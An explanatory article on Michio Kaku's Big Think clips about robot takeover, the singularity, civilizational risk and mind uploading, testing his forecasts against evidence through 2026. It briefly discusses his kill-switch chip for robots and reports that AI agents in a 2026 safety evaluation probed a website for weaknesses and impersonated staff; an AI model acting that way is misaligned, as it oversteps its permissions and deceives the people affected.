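# Michio Kaku's Big Think clips on robots, AI takeover and mind uploading (2010–2014)

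## What are the clips, and which dangers did Kaku warn of?

Michio Kaku, born in 1947, is an American theoretical physicist at the City College of New York who writes and broadcasts about the future of science. Between 2010 and 2014 he recorded many short videos for Big Think, a website that publishes interviews with experts. In some he discussed whether machines will become self-aware, whether they will take over, and whether a person's mind could be moved into one. In others he discussed how a civilization might destroy itself. His best-known suggestion was that engineers should put a chip in a robot's brain to switch it off if it has murderous thoughts.

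Kaku is a theoretical physicist who co-founded string field theory, a branch of string theory, which treats elementary particles as vibrations of minute strings. According to City College of New York's profile page, *Michio Kaku*, he joined the physics department in 1973, became a full professor in 1984, and has taught a course called Physics of Science Fiction alongside general physics and astronomy. Artificial intelligence is not his research field, and much of what he knew about it came from talking to people who work on it. He interviewed more than 300 scientists for his book *Physics of the Future* (2011), as Leonard noted in *Physics World*. In the clips, he therefore speaks as a physicist about the heat and leaking electrons that limit silicon chips, but as a well-informed outsider about what goals a machine might have.

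Peter Hopkins and Victoria Montgomery-Brown, two former producers of the television talk show *Charlie Rose*, founded Big Think in 2007 to publish short, serious interviews online. Most of the clips run two to six minutes, and each gives Kaku's unbroken answer to a single question. This leaves little room for argument. For example, nobody asks him how the chip he proposes would recognize a murderous thought.

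### The recordings

Kaku started a blog at Big Think, Dr. Kaku's Universe, in March 2010. That summer he was filming the second season of *Sci Fi Science* for the Science Channel, including one episode on stopping a revolt of the machines and another on beating an army of cyborgs. He invited the blog's readers to post questions on the show's subjects for him to answer on camera.

Paul Hoffman interviewed Kaku on 29 September 2010, and Big Think published a full transcript. It also cut the film into three parts, which Kaku announced on his website in the *Archive for October, 2010* (2010). Big Think's contributor page *Michio Kaku* lists "Inventions of the Future" at two minutes, "Will Mankind Destroy Itself" at six, and "How to Stop Robots from Killing Us" at four, which add up to the twelve minutes of the full interview.

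The answers to readers came out afterwards, one at a time, in a Wednesday series. At least one was recorded on the same day in the studio. Big Think dates the recording of "Could We Transport Our Consciousness Into Robots?" to 29 September 2010, but the clip appeared only in December. A forecast in one of these clips can therefore be some months older than the clip's release date. Kaku answered further questions for the site in 2012, and he returned to the studio for his book *The Future of the Mind*, which Doubleday published on 25 February 2014.

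The relevant clips, in order of release:

- **October 2010:** the three parts of the Hoffman interview.
- **Late 2010:** a three-minute answer on quantum computing and artificial intelligence, which Big Think introduced with the remark that today's robots are less intelligent than cockroaches.
- **December 2010:** "Could We Transport Our Consciousness Into Robots?" (three minutes).
- **January 2011:** "Can We Download Our Brains?" (two minutes).
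- **Early 2012:** "We Are Sitting Ducks for Solar Flares", and an answer on home-made viruses.
- **By May 2012:** a clip on the coming end of Moore's law.
- **By November 2012:** a clip on whether nanotechnology could create a utopia.
- **2014:** the videos for *The Future of the Mind*, among them one on storing a person's consciousness on a disc and one on why robots make better astronauts than humans.

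### Some vocabulary

The *singularity* is a supposed future point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. Many people who expect it imagine an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which do the same in turn. Kaku instead attributes believers' confidence to the steady growth of computer power.

That growth is called *Moore's law*. In *Physicist Michio Kaku*, a page on his Singularity Weblog, Nikola Danaylov (2014) traces it to a 1965 paper by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel. Under this law, the number of transistors that fit inexpensively on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Kaku uses a looser version, in which computer power doubles every 18 months. Over a decade, doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by 32, while doubling every 18 months multiplies it by about 100. Kaku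 also extends the law back a century to hand-cranked calculators. These had no transistors, so he is describing a trend in computing speed there rather than the one Moore observed.

*Mind uploading* means copying or moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer or robot. Kaku usually calls this a "download" or "transfer". The idea assumes that a mind depends on the pattern of the brain's circuits and not on the living tissue, so the same pattern in silicon would be the same mind. Philosophers dispute this assumption. Kaku treats uploading as possible in principle and a long way off.

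### From type zero to type one

Hoffman asked how likely mankind is to destroy itself. Kaku gave no probability but described stages of civilization, ranked by how much energy they command. A type one civilization controls all the energy of its planet, including its weather and volcanoes. A type two civilization uses the energy of a star, like the Federation in *Star Trek*, and Kaku calls it immortal because not even a supernova could destroy it. A type three civilization is galactic. Humanity, which still burns "dead plants, oil and coal", is type zero.

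The scheme goes back to the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who proposed the three upper types in 1964. The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned it into a continuous scale,

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

where P is the power a civilization uses, in watts. Type one then stands at 10¹⁶ watts. World energy use in 2010 was about 1.7 × 10¹³ watts, which makes K about 0.72.

Kaku said that anyone with a calculator could work out when humanity will reach type one, and that the answer is about 100 years. On Sagan's scale, however, energy use would have to grow almost 600-fold, which would take a century of growth at about 6.6 percent a year. At 2 or 3 percent, which is nearer the historical rate, it would take more than two centuries. A longer timeline doesn't weaken his warning, because if the transition between the stages is the dangerous part, a slower transition means more years of danger.

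Kaku worries about the transition to a type one civilization. A society making that transition has, for the first time, the means to kill itself off with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it still has the passions and sectarian hatreds of its past. He also sees evidence in every newspaper of an opposing trend, the birth of a tolerant, scientific, planetary culture. He describes the internet as its telephone system, English as its language, the European Union as the start of its economy, and rock music, Chanel bags and the Olympics as part of its culture. He sees terrorism as the countertrend, a revolt against that society by people who want a single creed. He does not know which trend will win.

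This is a lively description of 2010 but a weak argument about survival. Kaku does not explain why people who share a language and a taste in music should be less inclined to use the weapons they own, and many people who shared both have fought each other in civil wars. His economic example shows division as well as unity, since he says European countries banded together to compete with the United States, and Britain has since left. His account of terrorism is hard to test because he concedes that most terrorists could not articulate the motive he gives them and would not know what he was talking about.

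Kaku also points out that astronomers have found no other civilizations. If civilizations were common and usually survived, they should have found some by now. Perhaps most died at this stage, and future travellers will find planets with air left radioactive by nuclear war or with a runaway greenhouse effect. But the failure to find any is evidence about how long civilizations last only if they arise often and are close enough to detect. Kaku rightly hedges the argument with several maybes and a "who knows?"

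### Viruses, uranium and the sun

In 2012 Big Think asked Kaku which threats were the greatest danger to humanity that year. Honan's *What if DIY Biologists Create DIY Viruses?* reports that he named global warming, the enrichment of uranium by laser, and the chance that some government would one day turn a virus into a weapon. Laser enrichment uses finely tuned light to separate out the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It worries arms-control experts because a laser plant could be smaller than a conventional one and easier to hide. The last two threats are new routes to the nuclear and biological weapons he had named in 2010.

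In discussing viruses, Kaku suggested that high-school students could conceivably one day make new life forms for a science fair by typing the letters of the genetic code on a keyboard. Honan, rather than Kaku, spelled out the danger that an amateur might accidentally create and spread a deadly virus. Honan linked this to a dispute then in the news. A panel convened by the World Health Organization had just recommended publishing two experiments that produced mutant forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus, and some scientists feared that hobbyists would try to repeat them.

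Those experiments are better evidence for Kaku's fear about governments than for his fear about a student's science-fair project. They came from established influenza laboratories with trained staff and special containment, the kind of resources a government has, and they showed that a determined state could probably alter a dangerous virus. For the science-fair case to happen, synthesizing long stretches of DNA would have to become cheap, the companies that sell it would have to fail to check their orders, and the student would have to turn a sequence into a working organism. Kaku placed that case in the future and gave no date.

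When Big Think asked for the biggest disaster of 2012, Kaku dismissed the Mayan calendar and the rogue planet and chose solar flares. In the clip, which Big Think titled "We Are Sitting Ducks for Solar Flares", his example was the Carrington event of 1859, a solar storm that sent signals down idle telegraph wires, started fires and made the northern lights visible from Cuba. He said a storm of that size today would knock out satellites and power stations, affecting so many cities at once that they couldn't help each other. He expected refrigeration to fail and society to be thrown back perhaps a hundred years, possibly with food riots. The next such storm, he said, might come in the coming solar cycle or in a thousand years.

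This is the most concrete of his warnings, with more detail than anything he said about robots. It has a historical precedent, a physical mechanism and a price. He said the American Physical Society had petitioned Congress to spend a few hundred million dollars on sturdier satellites and power stations.

The nanotechnology clip contains a milder worry. Kaku suggested that in perhaps 100 years a "replicator" might rearrange atoms to make any object on request. He said earlier utopias failed because scarcity set people against each other. The replicator would end scarcity, but it would also remove the reason to work, and he wondered whether three to five percent of people would become permanent parasites. He took that figure from guesses about how many people would become addicts if all drugs were legal, so it isn't an estimate of how people would respond to replicators.

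### Where robots stand among the dangers

Kaku never listed robots and the other threats together, so any ranking has to be inferred from what he said about each and when he expected it. He described weapons as a present danger. He said robots would become "potentially dangerous" only once they were as clever as monkeys and could form their own plans, which he expected probably at the end of the century. The shut-off chip is his precaution for when that happens.

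The absence of robots from Kaku's 2012 list proves little, because Big Think had asked only about that year and he did not expect dangerous robots for decades. The 2010 interview is better evidence because Kaku chose to look at the next 100 years, which included the date he had just given for monkey-like machines. Hoffman's previous question had been about the singularity, yet Kaku talked for six minutes about how humanity might end without mentioning machines. He seems to have regarded them as a fixable problem to deal with when it arose.

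Most of the four-minute clip *How to Stop Robots From Killing Us* is about Moore's law and the limits of silicon, although Big Think asked in the blurb how people would make sure that machines "don't turn on us". Kaku mentions the chip only in a couple of sentences at the end, after saying that he does not know when, or whether, the singularity will come.

Kaku ranked the dangers in much the same order in later years. Creighton (2018), in *Powerful predictions for the future from a leading physicist*, reported that he saw automatic killing machines as the only immediate danger and put a robot takeover about a century away. Such weapons can be dangerous without making plans of their own because people can choose to deploy them.

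## When did Kaku expect intelligent machines, and how has the forecast fared?

Kaku could leave robots for later because he expected them to stay harmless for most of the century. In the September 2010 interview, Hoffman asked him whether he believed in the coming singularity. In Big Think's transcript, he answered "I don't know", basing this on an argument about computer chips.

Kaku argued that people can't date the singularity by extending Moore's law to the year when a machine matches a brain, because Moore's law has to end. As transistors shrink, chips run hotter until the silicon melts, and electrons leak out because their positions become uncertain under quantum mechanics. He expected the post-silicon era to begin in 10 to 15 years, between 2020 and 2025. Physicists were working on optical, quantum, DNA and protein computers as replacements, but none was ready, so nobody could say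 how fast computers would be after silicon or when they would be fast enough.

Kaku also argued that shoppers buy a new computer because it is faster than their old one. Once chips stop improving, he reasoned, shoppers will stop buying, and Silicon Valley could become a rust belt.

This is a good answer to people who name an exact year, but it gives no reason to expect intelligent machines late. Nobody in 2010 knew how much computing power such a machine would need, and the chips of 2020 might have turned out to be enough. Because the curve was in doubt, Kaku should have widened his range to include earlier dates as well as later ones, but he added only later ones.

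### From insects to monkeys

Kaku said he did not know, but he called it "definitely conceivable" that machines would be as smart as people by the end of the century, provided engineers solved the technical problems. A moment later, he said that machines of the time were as smart as insects and would become as smart as mice, then dogs and cats, and "probably by the end of the century, who knows", monkeys.

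Kaku gave the same date for human-level and monkey-level machines. The most charitable interpretation is that he thought human-level machines were possible by 2100 and monkey-level machines were likely by then.

Kaku was harsher about robots in the clip on quantum computing, which he recorded the same day. He said the best of them, in Japan and at MIT, had the wisdom of a lobotomized cockroach and took six hours to cross a room. They saw lines, circles and triangles better than people do, he said, but had no idea that they were looking at chairs and tables. His point about chairs and tables was fair, but the six-hour figure was three decades out of date. In 1979 the roboticist Hans Moravec got the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot, across a room full of chairs in about five hours. By 2010 Honda's ASIMO could already run.

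### The meeting at "Sylmar"

Kaku began his answer on the singularity by saying that the brightest minds in AI had met at "Sylmar". He said a reporter had asked them when machines would take over, and their answers ranged from 20 to 1,000 years, with some saying never. He added that some people even named 2029.

Kaku almost certainly meant Asilomar, a conference ground in Pacific Grove, California, rather than Sylmar, a district of Los Angeles. A transcriber may have misheard him. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of researchers at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. The page on AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names 25 participants and lists articles in the *New York Times* and *New Scientist* that July, which fits Kaku's remark that the meeting made headlines.

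The range of dates is harder to trace. Horvitz and Selman (2009), who chaired the panel, gave no dates in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control, and suggested that researchers tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. They also wrote that AI scientists openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was not on the panel, had long given 2029 as the year for human-level machines.

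Kaku said most of the experts gave a date and a few said never, while the chairs reported that doubt was the general view. Both accounts could be true of the same meeting, since Horvitz and Selman were summarizing 25 people in a few pages, and individuals may well have disagreed as widely as Kaku said. Despite the general doubt, the panel also wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Their report came out in August 2009, more than a year before the clips, so it is evidence of what specialists thought at the time and not a reply to Kaku.

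About five years after the panel, Selman's slides *Intelligence Explosion* described a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, who now saw progress speeding up dramatically. He attributed this mainly to machines beginning to see and hear. For decades, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that something else would supply the robot's perceptions. Selman described Stanley, the robot car that won a desert race in 2005, as still driving "blind". Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data, finally gave those older programs perceptions to work with.

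Kaku had made fun of this gap. He was right about what robots lacked, but he looked in the wrong place for the remedy. He said robots needed a new architecture and went straight on to molecular, atomic, optical and quantum computers. The core ideas behind deep learning dated from the mid-1980s, but by Selman's account they needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Ordinary silicon supplied the computing power. Selman admitted that specialists had not foreseen this either; many of them had given up on neural networks.

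### Six obstacles to a singularity

Kaku made a fuller case in *Physics of the Future*, where he listed six obstacles to a singularity. In *Speculating Around Speculative Singularity Roadblocks*, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) quoted and answered all six. Cannon thought the obstacles were at least as speculative as the singularity.

Kaku again began with chips, saying that progress would slow and might stop around 2020 to 2025. Cannon replied that the exponential trend had held for many years and that people could always find reasons to predict its end. He thought that even a few more decades of it would bring enormous change.

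Each was partly right. Transistors have kept shrinking since 2010, but each step now takes longer and costs more, much as Kaku expected. But the computing power used for AI has grown faster than his version of Moore's law. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short findings from a research group that tracks AI trends, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. It has therefore grown roughly 2.5 times a year, compared with about 1.6 times a year under Kaku's 18-month doubling.

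Companies achieved this largely by buying more chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, for example, Broadcom doubled the total computing power of its shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips rose by about 65 percent, so the computing power of the average chip rose by only about 20 percent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Spending has also risen. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

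Kaku asked whether the doubling could go on forever, and the answer is still no. The nearer limits for AI are now money and electricity, and growth has already slowed from the roughly sixfold rate that Epoch AI estimates for 2023. But his argument didn't consider that people who couldn't get much better chips might buy far more of them. The rust belt he forecast has not arrived either. He repeated that forecast to *LSE Business Review* in November 2021, this time linking it to the arrival of quantum computers. A year later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and demand for silicon chips surged.

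Two of Kaku's obstacles concern software. A computer that performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his figure for the speed of a brain, is not intelligent without the right programs. Software also may not match the exponential improvement of hardware, because basic research tends to stall for long periods and then advance suddenly. Cannon pointed to Watson, the IBM system that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and to a government report that found algorithms had improved faster than Moore's law.

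Kaku was right to distinguish speed from intelligence. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ calculations a second in November 2011, but the extra speed did not make it more intelligent. Deep learning also arrived as the sort of jump he described. He did not foresee that hardware and software would stop being separate problems. A neural network learns its program from examples instead of needing a person to write it, so more computing power makes the software better as well as faster.

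Kaku also doubted that a robot could build a copy of itself smarter than the original. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked on what a machine needs to copy itself, but had never asked whether the copy could be an improvement, and adding chips might only make it faster, not smarter. Cannon answered that a robot could become smarter first and then copy itself. His answer is better, because a trained AI model is a file, and anyone who improves it can copy the improved version exactly. This doesn't settle how far machines can improve machines without people. AI already helps to build AI. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI's researchers were roughly doubling their use of coding agents (programs that write and run software on their own) every month. But people are still working with the machines, so this falls short of an intelligence explosion.

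Kaku also expected reverse engineering the brain to take until the middle of the century, and making sense of the data to take decades more. Cannon expected the work to go like the mapping of the human genome, slowly at first and then very fast. Both men assumed that intelligent machines would require a detailed copy of the brain. Deep learning uses little from the brain beyond the loose idea of a neuron, so this obstacle, though real for brain science, did not hold up AI.

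Kaku's last point was that machines would become conscious gradually, along a spectrum, rather than suddenly. Cannon replied that machines might already be conscious to some extent, and challenged his readers to prove that he himself was conscious. Whether machines are conscious doesn't affect whether a singularity will come, because an intelligence explosion needs machines that are good at designing machines, and they could be good at that without being conscious.

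### The ladder in 2026

Nobody can check Kaku's date until 2100, but the stages he predicted along the way can be checked now. Sixteen years after the clip, his sequence would have machines roughly as intelligent as an insect or a mouse.

AI now does things that no mouse or monkey can. Epoch AI found that 25 percent of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. It also found that American adults could pick out pictures made by recent AI models only 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

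Other abilities lag far behind. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own office. They included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities, but none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. Robots have trouble with more basic tasks. According to the headline of a January 2026 *Fortune* story by Nick Lichtenberg, executives said robots were "close to figuring out door handles", which some cats can already open. A headline is thin evidence for the state of a whole field.

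Kaku's ladder has no rung for a system that contributes to research mathematics alongside a robot that struggles to leave the room. The ladder depends on abilities arriving in the order in which animals evolved them, with sight and movement early and abstract reasoning last. Computers have tended to gain them in the opposite order. Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that it was easier to make a computer play checkers well than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirteen years before Kaku compared machines to insects, so there was already evidence against the ladder when he described it.

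Kaku was mostly talking about robots, and his low opinion of machines has held up better for those that have to move around in the physical world. But he thought machines would become dangerous at the monkey stage because monkeys make their own plans, and a machine can do that without a body. According to Epoch AI, AI agents probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated members of staff in October 2026, during an outside safety evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. They reached no private data. By Kaku's reckoning, software should have had the mind of an insect at that time, but these agents were pursuing unwelcome strategies.

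### The quantum wildcard

Kaku allowed for one surprise, quantum computing. When a viewer named Antonio Amorelli asked whether it would make self-aware AI more likely, Kaku called it "the wildcard" and said it could change the whole landscape of artificial intelligence. He explained that an ordinary bit is either zero or one, while an electron's spin can be up, down or a mixture of both, and a quantum computer calculates with such mixtures. But a passing truck or a cosmic ray can destroy them. He said the world record at the time was using five atoms to calculate that three times five is fifteen.

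Kaku seems to have had in mind a 2001 IBM experiment that used seven atomic nuclei to factor 15 into 3 and 5, which is harder than multiplying 3 by 5. The more serious gap is that he never said why a quantum computer would help a robot recognize a chair, let alone know that it was a robot.

Kaku had not filled that gap by 2023, when he published *Quantum Supremacy*, a book about quantum computing. In *Book Review*, Scott Aaronson, a leading theorist in the field, called it the worst book he had ever come across on the subject. He objected above all to Kaku's claim that a quantum computer analyzes every possible path at once. A measurement gives only one random outcome, so a quantum algorithm has to make the useful outcome likely. Aaronson thought quantum computers could plausibly speed up some chemistry, but called the promises about machine learning "almost entirely wishful thinking". If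 he is right, quantum computing was never likely to matter much for AI. It has not so far, and today's leading models run on conventional silicon chips.

Aaronson also caught an elementary error in Kaku's claim that the time an ordinary computer needs to factor a number N grows like eᴺ. Trying divisors one after another takes only about √N steps. For a number around one million, that is about a thousand steps, while eᴺ would have more than 400,000 digits.

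Other specialists agreed with him. Sanders, in *Michio Kaku’s book “Quantum Supremacy” neither supreme nor particularly quantum*, wrote that newcomers would finish the book knowing less than when they started. *Quantum hyperbole* (2023), a milder review in Shaastra, the magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, described the technology as promising but said Kaku oversold it. Modak (2023), a layman, wrote a friendly review in *From Subatomic Particles to the Cosmos, and Every Bird in Between*, a *New York Times* round-up of audiobooks, introducing Kaku as a renowned translator of theoretical physics and admitting to not having known what quantum theory was.

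These reviews are of a book on a different subject, published more than a decade after the clips, but they bear on how far to trust Kaku outside his own research. He had interviewed hundreds of scientists for *Physics of the Future*, but Aaronson found that the acknowledgments of *Quantum Supremacy* listed famous physicists and no living researcher in quantum computing.

### From tape recorders to merging

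While promoting that book on CNN in August 2023, Kaku dismissed chatbots as "glorified tape recorders". He argued that a chatbot takes snippets people have put on the web, splices them together and passes the result off as its own (Hetzner, 2023, *Top physicist says chatbots are just ‘glorified tape recorders’*). He granted that chatbots produce text efficiently but complained that they cannot tell truth from falsehood. That complaint was fair, and such errors were common in 2023. The tape recorder comparison has held up less well, because a machine that only replays the web could not make a substantial contribution to new mathematics.

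His tone has varied since. He discussed AI on Fox News in December 2025, and his official website's *Kaku on AI "Double-Edged Sword"* (2025) summarized his theme as "equal parts threat and opportunity". In March 2026 he played down the threat again in a conversation with the actress and neuroscientist Mayim Bialik, a transcript of which The Singju Post (2026) published. He said that people exaggerate the danger and that AI only sounds intelligent because it draws on what people have programmed into it. He told her that robots have the intelligence of a cockroach or an insect, and that they will become as smart as a mouse, a rat, a rabbit and eventually a dog or a cat, "perhaps by the end of this century".

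In 2010, Kaku expected machines to be as intelligent as monkeys by 2100. Sixteen years later, despite rapid progress in AI, he still placed current machines at the lowest level of his scale, and his forecast for 2100 had dropped by one level. He had grown more confident about the longer term. He had once said he didn't know whether the singularity would come, but he now told Bialik that robots will at some point become more intelligent than people, and that people should merge with them rather than fight them.

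## Did Kaku think a mind could be moved into a machine?

The most complete way to merge with a machine would be to move the mind out of the brain. Kaku discussed this in two answers to Big Think's readers, in 2010 and 2011, but never settled whether the result would still be the same person.

### One neuron at a time

A reader, Robin de Roover, asked whether consciousness is imprinted in the brain and whether teleportation could transfer it. Kaku did not address teleportation. He said that tens of thousands of papers had produced no suitable definition of consciousness, then described two ways of moving it.

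In the first, engineers build a perfect robot body with no brain. They then remove a person's neurons one at a time, adding a transistor to the robot for each. The person stays awake throughout, thinking partly in each head because wires connect the two half-brains. After a few hours the skull is empty and the robot has a complete brain. Kaku asked, "Is that really you?" and moved on without answering.

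Kaku attributed this idea only to people who believe it will happen one day. The best-known version comes from Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) imagined a robot surgeon that scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program to imitate it. The patient gets a button that switches between the real tissue and the program. If pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. At the end, the old body dies and the surgeon connects the computer to a new body.

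Kaku left out Moravec's safeguard, a button that lets the patient test each piece of the copy before losing the original. He also reduced Moravec's program to one transistor per neuron, which couldn't work because a transistor is a switch, while a neuron combines signals from many other cells and changes with use. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) estimates that simulating one mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At roughly one transistor per bit, that is more than 100,000 transistors for storage alone. The mistake doesn't undermine the principle, since a big enough circuit could be used instead of the single transistor.

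Kaku took the second method from *The 6th Day*, an Arnold Schwarzenegger film in which villains come back as clones with their old memories. Somebody would have to record all the memories in a brain and insert them into the clone. Kaku said this was far beyond existing technology. Unlike the first method, this one makes a copy, so the original person could go on living alongside the clone.

### The memory chip

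Kaku claimed that scientists had taken the first steps toward moving a mind into a machine. He said scientists at Caltech had used a chip to duplicate the functions of the part of a mouse's brain that processes memories.

Kaku almost certainly meant Theodore Berger's work at the University of Southern California (USC), also in the Los Angeles area. Popular Science's *The Memory Hacker* (2007) had described Berger's chip and his laboratory's slices of rat brain three years earlier. According to USC Viterbi's *ISI Part of $16.4 Million Effort to Build Cognitive Prosthesis* (2009), Berger and Samuel Deadwyler of Wake Forest University were preparing a paper on an artificial hippocampus that had worked in a rat. The hippocampus is the part of the brain that turns new experiences into lasting memories. By 2014 Kaku was crediting Wake Forest and USC.

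The device has two sets of electrodes linked by a mathematical model. The first set records neurons firing in one region of the hippocampus. The model predicts how the next region would normally respond, and the second set stimulates that region to match. Berger's group tested it on rats that had to press one lever, wait, and then choose the other. *Memory Prosthesis*, a review of the field, reports that rats with a damaged connection between the two regions succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with the chip and less than 50 percent without it, which is no better than guessing between two levers.

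In the clip Kaku described this cautiously, adding that it did not mean anyone could encode memories with a chip. He was bolder in 2014, when he told Nautilus in *Michio Kaku Explains Consciousness for You* that scientists had recorded a mouse's memory and reinserted it after the mouse forgot, and that students might one day learn calculus by pushing a button. Berger had described his work more modestly in MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life*. "We're not putting individual memories back into the brain," he said, adding that his team was restoring the capacity to form them.

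Kaku could have pointed to a closer match. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (December 2013), Deadwyler, Berger and their colleagues took firing patterns from trained rats and used them to stimulate rats that had never experienced the task's delay. The second group then performed better. But a pattern that helps a rat remember a lever is very far from a knowledge of calculus. Researchers have since applied the method to people. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review, reports that the model accurately predicted the firing of hippocampal neurons in eight patients with epilepsy. This may lead to a treatment for memory loss, though the method still relies almost entirely on the patient's own brain.

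### The tape recorder

In the second clip, "Can We Download Our Brains?", a reader named Tomas Aftalion asked whether people would be able to transfer their memories to a synthetic medium "in our lifetime". According to Big Think's transcript, Kaku imagined sitting next to a tape recorder that answers questions as he would and improves until it has picked up the nuances of his personality. He said the recorder isn't really him, but then questioned this himself, asking "or is it?"

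Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a *simulation* of a brain, which gives the same outputs as the original, from an *emulation*, which gives the same outputs because it reproduces the processes that caused them. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If a user asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably give a plausible but made-up answer. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

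Kaku was right to doubt that the recorder was him, because it is a simulation and more nuance would only make it a better simulation. He used the same image in 2023 to belittle chatbots, but in 2011 he was asking a harder question, whether a person is anything more than "a bunch of neurons with a certain programming".

Answering Aftalion's question about timing, he then said he didn't expect to see uploading in our lifetime, because brains and digital computers work differently. Unlike a computer, he said, the brain has no central processor, operating system or software, and no programming at all. He described it as a "learning machine" that masters one task after another.

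This is no longer a good reason to expect a delay. Kaku treated "digital" and "learning" as opposites, but the neural networks behind today's AI learn on ordinary digital chips. Moravec had discussed such networks in the same article as his robot surgeon, and thought they learned about as well as slugs. Kaku still drew this contrast in 2014, when he told Tim Dean, for Cosmos' *The mind of Michio Kaku*, that a laptop is just as stupid today as it was yesterday.

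A narrower version of his point still holds. A typical language model does most of its learning before release, and its network then stays fixed while people use it, whereas a person's brain changes all the time. An upload that could not change would be unable to form lasting memories of anything after the scan. So an emulation has to reproduce the way a particular brain learns, which is harder than building a machine that learns in some way.

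Kaku also said that digitizing information was the easy part, because "we can simply scan information into a computer", but scanning a brain has turned out to be one of the hardest parts.

### A backup by midcentury

Kaku was more hopeful three years later, in 2014, when a Reddit user asked him whether someone who lived another 50 years could move into a machine. In his reply, which appears in Afflictor's *By Midcentury, We May Have Brain 2.0*, he said that large American and European brain projects might produce a backup copy of the brain by midcentury. A person's genome and *connectome*, the complete map of connections between neurons, would then survive death, "so our consciousness does not have to die when we die". Laser beams might carry it into space, an idea Moravec had also described.

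The dates can be partly reconciled. Kaku would be 103 in 2050, so he might not live to see a backup at midcentury. The date also matches his forecast in *Physics of the Future* for reverse engineering the brain. But in 2014 he dropped the extra decades he had allowed for making sense of the data, and treated a map of the brain as nearly the same thing as the mind.

Maps of the genome and of the brain's connections leave a lot out. A genome holds no memories, which is why identical twins don't share them. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but most existing ones lack the molecular detail that determines how strong each connection is.

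Big Think's *This is Your Brain on a Laser Beam*, a notice for *The Future of the Mind*, said that a person's entire being might one day be available on a disc. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images needed to map a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least 20 billion discs of 100 gigabytes each. The finished map would be much smaller. The brain has some 100 trillion connections, according to Gawrylewski's *The brain, solved*, and at ten bytes each they would fit on about 10,000 discs.

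### Counting feedback loops

In 2010 Kaku complained that nobody could define consciousness. Later, in *The Future of the Mind*, he defined it as the set of feedback loops that a system needs to build a model of its place in space, in relation to others and in time. In his theory, more loops mean more consciousness. A thermostat is at the bottom of level 0 because it has only one loop, which measures the temperature and reacts to it. Plants have a few more loops but are also at level 0.

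In Kaku's scheme, reptiles reach level I because they model space, including where their prey is. Monkeys and other social animals reach level II because they also model one another. Only humans reach level III, because they use their model to predict the future and plan for it. Kaku told Nautilus that he had borrowed the scheme from physics, where a researcher locates an electron, works out its relation to other particles and predicts its motion. A creature becomes self-aware, in his account, when it includes itself in its model. He said that IBM's Watson lacked self-awareness because it did not know that it was a computer or that it had won a quiz show.

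One advantage of the theory is that it is specific enough to be shown wrong. Kaku said that animals don't understand tomorrow and that hibernation is only instinct, but in 2007 Nicola Clayton's group at Cambridge had shown that western scrub jays store food in the room where they have learned to expect no breakfast. Kaku also gives no rule for deciding where one loop ends and the next begins, which makes loops hard to count. Under the theory, a modern thermostat with a humidity sensor and a clock would presumably be more conscious than an old one.

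Dean, a philosopher by training, found the theory appealingly tractable but had a deeper objection. He thought it explained cognition, the information processing that produces behaviour, but not why this processing comes with experience, such as the way red looks or a new love aches. A creature could conceivably build all of Kaku's models and feel nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers calls explaining experience the "hard problem" of consciousness.

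Kaku replied that the question would fade away. He said biologists once argued about what life is, but stopped when they found many gradations between living and non-living things. He also imagined a robot that knows the whole spectrum of red and how red appears to different animals, and said it would conclude that humans don't understand red.

The comparison with life is weaker than it sounds, because biologists wanted to explain how living things grow, reproduce and repair themselves, and once they had found the mechanisms there was little left to explain. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, accepts that we could work out from full physical knowledge whether a system is alive or intelligent, but argues that this knowledge would not settle what the system experiences. He cites Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact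 about colour, but does not know what seeing red is like.

Kaku's robot is a lot like Mary, except that it has colour sensors, and his argument depends on that difference. He told Nautilus that blind people cannot understand redness, even though they can learn the spectrum and recite the poetry. So he agrees that knowing the facts is not enough, and he must think that sensing supplies the rest. But Dean's objection still holds, because Kaku doesn't explain why a sensor's signal should feel like anything.

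### Scanning a brain

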